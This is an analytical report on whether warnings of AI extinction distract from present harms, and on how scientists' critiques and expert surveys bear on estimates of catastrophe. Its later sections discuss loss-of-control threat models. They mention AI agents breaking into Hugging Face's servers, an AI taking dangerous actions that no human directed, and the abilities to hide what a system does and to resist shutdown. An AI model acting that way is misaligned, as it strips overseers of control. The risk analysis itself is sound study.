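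Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says the study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more fairly concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

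Longer trends fit the study's result. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, when both open letters appeared, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the letters may have had little to do with the rise, but concern about everyday AI did not collapse when people began to talk about extinction.

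Campaigners have found that talk of extinction does not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy groups and want to mobilise people, so they had no obvious reason to play down a message that worked.

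### Laws, grants and news coverage

The second claim is about institutions, which nobody can assign at random to read different headlines. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation
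- it lets companies steer discussion towards future dangers
- it leads politicians to legislate for future AI

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. The argument concludes that talk of extinction does so. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction, and that the money could pay for work on either present harms or extinction risk.

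On legislation, they point to President Biden's executive order of 2023, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. On the other side, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google.)

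Their examples show that present harms still get attention, but they don't rule out distraction, because present harms might have got more attention without the talk of extinction. California lawmakers spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and might have spent them on something else.

The same problem affects any count of news stories. Suppose a newspaper ran 10 stories a month about AI in 2022, 9 of them on present harms, and now runs 40, with 24 on present harms and 16 on extinction. The share of stories on present harms has fallen from 90 percent to 60 percent, but their number has more than doubled. The extinction stories displaced 16 stories on present harms if the editor would otherwise have run 40 of those, but they displaced none if extinction is what got the editor interested in AI.

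There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction has drawn money away from other work on AI. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on people today. So organisations that work on present harms did not lose all their support after the letters, but foundations take months to arrange grants and may have decided on some of these earlier. A proper test would need figures for total spending on each kind of work over several years and an estimate of what funders would have done without the letters.

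Experts' concerns are spread over several dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8 percent, the centralisation of power by 23.5 percent and disinformation by 22.1 percent. If the experts had picked at random, each area would have got 12.5 percent. Unlike the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi used, this question made people choose between risks, but there was no such survey of the same experts before 2023 to compare it with.

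Most of these figures come from rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when wealthy countries worry about extinction, they try to minimise future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists in poorer ones. It gives the example of online misinformation in Kenya. If distraction harms people there, surveys of Americans and Britons won't show it.

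Attention to extinction has risen and fallen since 2023, which allows a rough test of whether it distracts from other work on AI. The British government's 2023 summit on AI focused on extreme risks. By the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), policymakers had moved away from existential risk. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a podcast by saying that people had moved on. Then the Hugging Face break-in and a resignation at Anthropic brought the topic back. Arthur Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview published in the French newspaper Libération on 4 October, says that alarm about AI had become the dominant discourse within a few weeks.

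If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, those harms should have gained attention in 2025 and lost it this autumn. The Paris summit casts some doubt on the first prediction. JD Vance, the American vice president, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, so some of the attention that left extinction went to growth instead of bias or surveillance. One speech proves little, but it suggests that worry about extinction and worry about present harms may rise and fall together.

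Brookings thought the move away from talk of extinction was "all to the good", because resources were limited and general intelligence seemed remote. It still wanted developers to address the danger before they built such systems. That order is reasonable if people get enough warning that such systems are coming. Brookings also held that AI models do nothing unless people tell them to, but a year later OpenAI reported dangerous actions that no human had directed.

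### Whether it discourages young people

Jordan's complaint that talk of extinction demoralises people in their twenties would be the easiest of the three to check directly, because researchers could ask them. He repeated it to Cerf, saying that as the dominant discourse it was "very, very harmful" for technology, for young people and for the mindset of whole countries. LeCun has made a similar claim. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports his view that extinction fears are "extremely destructive", and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take jobs and cause human extinction. He cited no survey, and he combined two fears that might have quite different effects.

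The best figures on students are about jobs. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an online survey of 3,801 American college students in October 2025. It found that 42 percent of bachelor's degree students and 56 percent of those on shorter associate degrees had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) adds that 16 percent had already changed. Among technology students, 70 percent were reconsidering their major, as were 52 percent of engineering students.

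Gallup's question concerned AI's effect on the job market and on particular industries. The answers therefore can't show whether fear of extinction played any part, even though the technology students seem to fit Jordan's account because they are the ones who would build things. Gallup also recruited people who had volunteered for an online panel and asked them almost a year before this autumn's alarm.

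*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2024 poll that asked university students whether the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but that is a different question from what careers they plan to pursue. To separate the effects of the two fears, researchers could give some students an article about extinction, others one about unemployment, others both and others neither, then ask them all about their career plans. The study would have to include young researchers, since Jordan is worried about them in particular.

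Jordan himself has given students reasons to worry about work. In his commencement speech at Berkeley in May, excerpted in Bengali in *এআই–যুগে টিকে থাকতে কী করবেন, পড়ুন কম্পিউটারবিজ্ঞানীর পরামর্শ*, he told graduates that many jobs, including computer programming, would disappear or change unpredictably within a decade. He added that work built on human connection would survive and grow. A student who heard the speech could give up programming because of that forecast rather than because of talk of extinction.

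His interview with Cerf also weakens his case. Cerf asked him whether the young researchers he meets share the fear of extinction, and he answered, "Not among researchers." He said the fear was common among young employees of the AI companies, many of whom he considers naive and not really engineers. If researchers don't share the fear, it probably isn't demoralising many of them, unless those who felt it had already left. The employees he describes find the subject exciting, and he compares them to people talking in Parisian cafés in the 1920s.

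### A warning can distract and be true

Whether talk of extinction distracts people from other problems with AI is a separate question from whether AI could kill everyone, since a warning can distract people and still be correct.

Richards and colleagues give separate reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. They say AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to preserve us, at least until machines ran the whole economy. They expect that to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would be very good at persuasion and would probably find ways to get what it needs. Settling this dispute could change a reader's estimate of how likely extinction is.

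The charge of distraction rests on the disputed assumption that extinction by AI is improbable. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which we spend little on because it is improbable, and the comparison holds only if extinction by AI is improbable too. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, makes the same assumption when it calls for discussion of "actual risks" instead of existential ones.

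Talk of extinction could still increase the risk by distracting people from work that would reduce it. Jordan told Cerf that the Hugging Face break-in was above all a case of bad engineering. Suppose ordinary security work, such as keeping agents off other companies' servers, would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, but talk of superintelligence draws away half the engineers, so the chance falls only to 1.5 percent. Critics who believe this should raise their estimate of the danger, as should those who accept *Nature*'s argument that talk of doom feeds an arms race between countries.

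It could also matter if it gave people a reason to discount the warnings. Jordan calls the companies' requests for regulation "theater" and thinks that saving humanity will give them an excuse when they miss their financial targets. LeCun says that chief executives have an interest in making their products sound powerful. If an executive would have given a warning whether or not it was true, the warning tells a reader little, but discounting it only returns her to the estimate of the risk she had before. There are also interests on the other side, since LeCun worked for Meta for many years and Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors.

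Jordan doesn't accuse everyone of self-interest. He told Cerf that Bengio was "a little different" because Bengio does things that directly focus on safety. He objects to Hinton's reasoning about fusing many artificial brains and finds no step of it credible, starting with the claim that we know how the brain works. He may be right about the brain, but developers already routinely train copies of one network on different data and merge what they learn.

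## What these critiques imply for estimates of catastrophe

The effect of a critique on an estimate of catastrophe depends on which step of the argument it weakens. Many critiques of AGI weaken only one step, though Jordan finds no step of Hinton's reasoning credible, which makes it sound as if the danger must be close to zero.

### The estimate in four parts

The chain of probabilities at the start of the report covered only a machine that escapes control. If we add a term for other routes, the chance of a catastrophe by some date T is roughly

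P(catastrophe by T) ≈ A × L × H + M

- A (arrival) is the chance that somebody builds strong AI by T.
- L (loss of control) is the chance that people lose control of it, if somebody does.
- H (harm) is the chance that a catastrophe follows, if they lose control.
- M (misuse and accidents) is the chance of a catastrophe by T without strong AI, for instance because people use weaker AI to make weapons.

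The sum slightly overcounts because both things could happen. It also leaves out the case where a strong AI obeys a murderous owner, which would need its own term. The figures in this example are invented.

| Case | A | L | H | A × L × H | With 1% for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6% | 7% |
| Strong AI is unlikely by the chosen date | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2% | 3% |
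| Same sceptic, much later date | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6% | 7% |
| Control is easy | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Doubts that strong AI will arrive soon lower the estimate only until it arrives. Showing that control is easy would lower the estimate at every horizon, and the product would be only 1 percent even if strong AI were certain to arrive. Neither argument changes M, which makes up more than half of the total in the last row. In reality, M would also grow with time, since a longer period leaves more chances for misuse.

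The return to 6 percent assumes that L is the same no matter when strong AI arrives. If people used the extra decades to learn how to control strong AI, L would fall.

### Which part each scientist disputes

| Scientist | Arrival of strong AI | Loss of control | Known probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Language models have brought it little closer, but nothing in principle prevents it | Nobody knows how to prevent it | None, and he rejects other people's |
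| Jordan | The goal is too vague, and machines won't match human abstract reasoning "for the foreseeable future" | People won't take orders from computers | None |
| Valiant | Machines can become educable | Only if people allow it | None |
| Domingos | "A hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude" | Whoever writes the objective stays in charge | None, though he has given dates for AGI |

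Pearl's two views have opposite effects on the estimate. To use invented figures again, if his doubts about language models cut A from 0.6 to 0.2, and his fears about control raise L from 0.2 to 0.6, the product is still 6 percent. People who quote only his doubts about language models leave out his fears about control, which could offset them.

The other three make claims about L, which matter most because they would lower the estimate permanently. These claims are less well supported than the claims about A. Jordan gave reasons for wanting people to stay in charge, Valiant's "only if we allow it" leaves open whether we will, and Domingos's argument that solutions are easy to check doesn't cover everything a system might do. None of the four says much about H. Valiant and Pearl accept that bad actors can misuse AI, which is part of M.

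### Pearl's refusal to give a number

On Making Sense in January 2026, Harris said that heads of AI companies put the chance of an existential disaster at around 20 percent and were still going as fast as possible. Pearl replied that anyone who says 20 percent or 5 percent is just talking, because we have no technical way to predict whether we can control AGI.

Harris then compared the companies with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere but calculated that the chance was tiny. The comparison supports Pearl's position more than Harris noticed. The physicists could work out how much energy burning nitrogen would release and how fast the hot gas would lose it. There is no comparable theory of how a machine more capable than its makers will behave.

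The objection can be stated precisely with methods from Pearl's own field, though he didn't use them. In the example of the two coin models, the observed frequencies showed only that the effect of forcing X to be 1 was between 0.45 and 0.95. Nobody has observed a strong AI, so without further assumptions L could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Experiments on weaker systems narrow that range only if we assume that stronger systems will behave similarly.

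Like Jordan's correction method, the objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones, so Domingos can't use it to defend his own confidence.

Hinton agrees with Pearl that there is no reliable way to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but he gives estimates anyway. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which reports his own range as 10 to 20 percent. On the BBC he said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

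### Estimating without an instrument

People who estimate the probability of extinction can answer that they are reporting a degree of belief, not a measurement, and that others can check such beliefs for consistency. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance by 2040, for example, can't consistently give it a 5 percent chance by 2050. On ordinary questions, we can check whether the things a forecaster calls 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten. Nobody can run that check on extinction, so a forecaster's good record on elections or benchmarks is only indirect support for their extinction estimate.

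Others give a range. In *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence*, Shapira asked Harlan Stewart for his p(doom), and Stewart said between 60 and 90 percent. He explained that he gave a range to show he wasn't measuring anything. He also distinguished this overall figure from the chance of disaster if somebody built a superintelligence tomorrow with current methods. In the formula, that chance is L × H with A set to 1, so two people can agree on one figure and differ widely on the other.

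A range still mixes up chance and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates them with the example of a die that has one face you know is a star, two you know are blank, and three you haven't seen. You can be 1/6 certain that the next roll will be a star and 2/6 certain that it won't, and you are ignorant about the other 3/6. He writes this as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star. Its Plausibility is 1 minus the 2/6 certainty against it, or 4/6.

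An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the numbers are the probabilities assigned to catastrophe, to no catastrophe, and to "don't know". The expert claims a lot of knowledge in the first case and almost none in the second. Both cases have a third as much evidence for catastrophe as against it, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first and 0.997 in the second, and a minister would want to know which one the expert meant.

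Lohn's triplets suit Pearl well. Pearl sees no theoretical barrier to a dominating species and has no evidence of how likely one is, so he would assign nearly all of his triplet to ignorance. Domingos would assign nearly all of his to the middle value, certainty that there will be no catastrophe, and would then have to produce evidence for it. Neither man has given a probability, but their positions are very different.

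Triplets don't determine what anyone should do, though, and governments have to decide whether to act in the meantime. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* argues that even a 1 percent chance that within a decade we develop technology we can't be confident of surviving would justify urgent investigation and precautions. On this approach, we only need to know whether the probability is above a threshold, not its exact value.

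Suppose a precaution would do as much harm as a million deaths but halve the chance of eight billion deaths. It would be worth taking if that chance were above 0.025 percent without it. People who put the chance at 2 percent or 17 percent should accept the precaution, and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should refuse. Comparing estimates with this threshold is more useful than arguing about whether 2 or 17 percent is right, but the assumption that the precaution would halve the chance is itself a guess about L. The argument is strongest for research and for precautions that do little harm, and weaker for a long ban on development, which would do much more.

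### What surveys and panels have found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

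The group asked the general question again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions). In May and June 2026, it asked them to forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for a world in which, by 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the medians.

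| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
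| Superforecasters, in a study Lohn cites | Extinction by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

The two 10 percent figures in the table describe different events. A researcher who expects machines to rule over eight billion living people would count that outcome when answering the AI Impacts survey but not when answering the panel's question. The panel's event would include a disaster that killed a billion people and left seven billion alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about H. A process that destroyed the world's institutions would cause extinction only if some additional mechanism reached every survivor.

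The researchers also disagree widely, which the median alone doesn't show. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a chart of the 2024 answers with quartiles at 1, 10 and 25 percent. Five people who answered 0, 1, 10, 25 and 55 percent would have a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.2 percent, close to the real mean. Some very high answers raise the mean, so the median is a better measure of what a typical researcher thinks.

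The sample also has problems. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about one in ten replied. Its researchers think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. Who answers can greatly affect the result. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk gave a median of about 50 percent on a similar question.

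Estimates also depend on wording. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and other colleagues found in the 2023 survey that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, reports that a change of wording in one of the institute's 2023 surveys altered the estimates by a factor of 750,000, enough to turn 5 percent into about 1 in 15 million.

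Some of the disagreement between experts may also be about definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 percent, 250 times higher. When the institute asked about the chance of more than 60 percent of people dying within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1 percent and 32 percent, a 32-fold difference.

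M depends heavily on how bad an event has to be to count. In late 2025, the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" meant roughly a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85 percent, but if the experts had the same few events in mind for each risk, it could be little more than 10 percent. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so these estimates are compatible with an M for extinction of 1 percent or much less.

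### Forecasts that already include the response

Many of these estimates depend on what governments do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some recent ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A survey respondent who thinks governments will probably step in would give a much lower figure, but might still agree with Williams about what happens if they don't.

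A reader commenting on Hanania's post pointed out that some forecasters are calm because they expect regulation, so nobody should use their forecasts as a reason not to regulate. Survey respondents estimate how likely a catastrophe is, all things considered, which is a question on the first rung of Pearl's ladder (association). A government deciding whether to regulate needs to compare P(catastrophe | do(regulate)) with P(catastrophe | do(nothing)), which is a question on the second rung (intervention).

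Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance of strict rules, which would leave a 1 percent risk, and a 10 percent chance of no rules, which would leave a 30 percent risk. She reports 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 percent. If a minister decides that this figure is low enough and drops the rules, the risk becomes 30 percent by the forecaster's own estimate. These numbers are invented, but some panel members expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity, so their forecasts are probably lower because of that expectation.

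### Who has authority on which part

Causal inference and learning theory bear most directly on A. Pearl's work shows what nobody can learn from passive data, and Valiant's shows which learning problems take too much computation. Neither result gives a date, which also depends on money, chips and new ideas, and researchers' forecasts of dates have been unreliable. Between the last two AI Impacts surveys, the median year by which researchers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. When it asked a similar-sounding question in 2024, about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the corresponding gap in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years.

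They have some authority on L. Russell's mathematics of a machine that asks before acting and Everitt's incentive diagrams both come out of this kind of work, and Valiant's formula shows how little a limited number of tests can prove about rare disasters. But L also depends on whether companies under pressure will refuse to hand over power, which is a question for economists and political scientists. Jordan's work on incentives is relevant, but he has mostly used it for other purposes.

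A Turing Award does little to qualify someone to estimate H and M. Whether an escaped machine could kill a billion people depends on viruses, power grids, weapons and how societies respond to emergencies. A virologist who has never trained a neural network probably knows more about that than any of the four.

Experts disagree a lot even about AI itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up about half of the total variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts on a wide range of AI questions, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. Choosing one famous scientist to believe is therefore a poor method. Horvitz and Domingos both worked on probability and AI, yet Horvitz signed the statement on extinction and Domingos makes jokes about it. It makes more sense to take a scientist's argument seriously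 where he has a result, and to treat his opinion on the rest as that of a well-informed outsider.

### What "language models will not reach AGI" is worth

The claim that language models are a dead end bears on A, and only on one way of getting there. Here is a reader with invented beliefs about when strong AI will arrive:

| | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| If language models can lead to it | 50% | 65% |
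| If they can't | 10% | 55% |
| Her estimate when she is undecided | 30% | 60% |
| Her estimate when she is 80% sure they can't | 18% | 57% |

With L still at 0.2 and H at 0.5, becoming 80 percent sure cuts her estimate of catastrophe by 2036 from 3 percent to 1.8 percent. The critique should matter for this estimate because the reduction is large. Her estimate for 2100 falls only from 6 percent to 5.7 percent, because she expects somebody to find another way within the century.

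The claim should also count for less than it did in 2023, now that a current system has worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by experimenting. It barely affects M, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be strong AI. Many people who hear that this method will fail conclude that there is nothing to worry about, but Pearl, who makes the claim himself, does not.

The limits of current systems better support a low near-term estimate. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. People can test for these abilities, and a sceptic who tracked them would not have to predict which method will fail.

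The expert panel's answers suggest that a delay might help more than this reader thinks. The panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher if progress by 2030 is rapid than if it is slow, so the experts don't expect the risks in the two scenarios to become equal even after seventy years. Forecasters on both sides wrote that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. A later arrival would then come with a lower L in the formula, and if the critics are right about language models, that would mean a lasting improvement in our chances.

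But that depends on people using the time, and on what replaces language models. If the replacement is the kind of curious machine Pearl imagines, which learns by experimenting on whatever is around it, L might be higher than for a system that learned mostly by reading.
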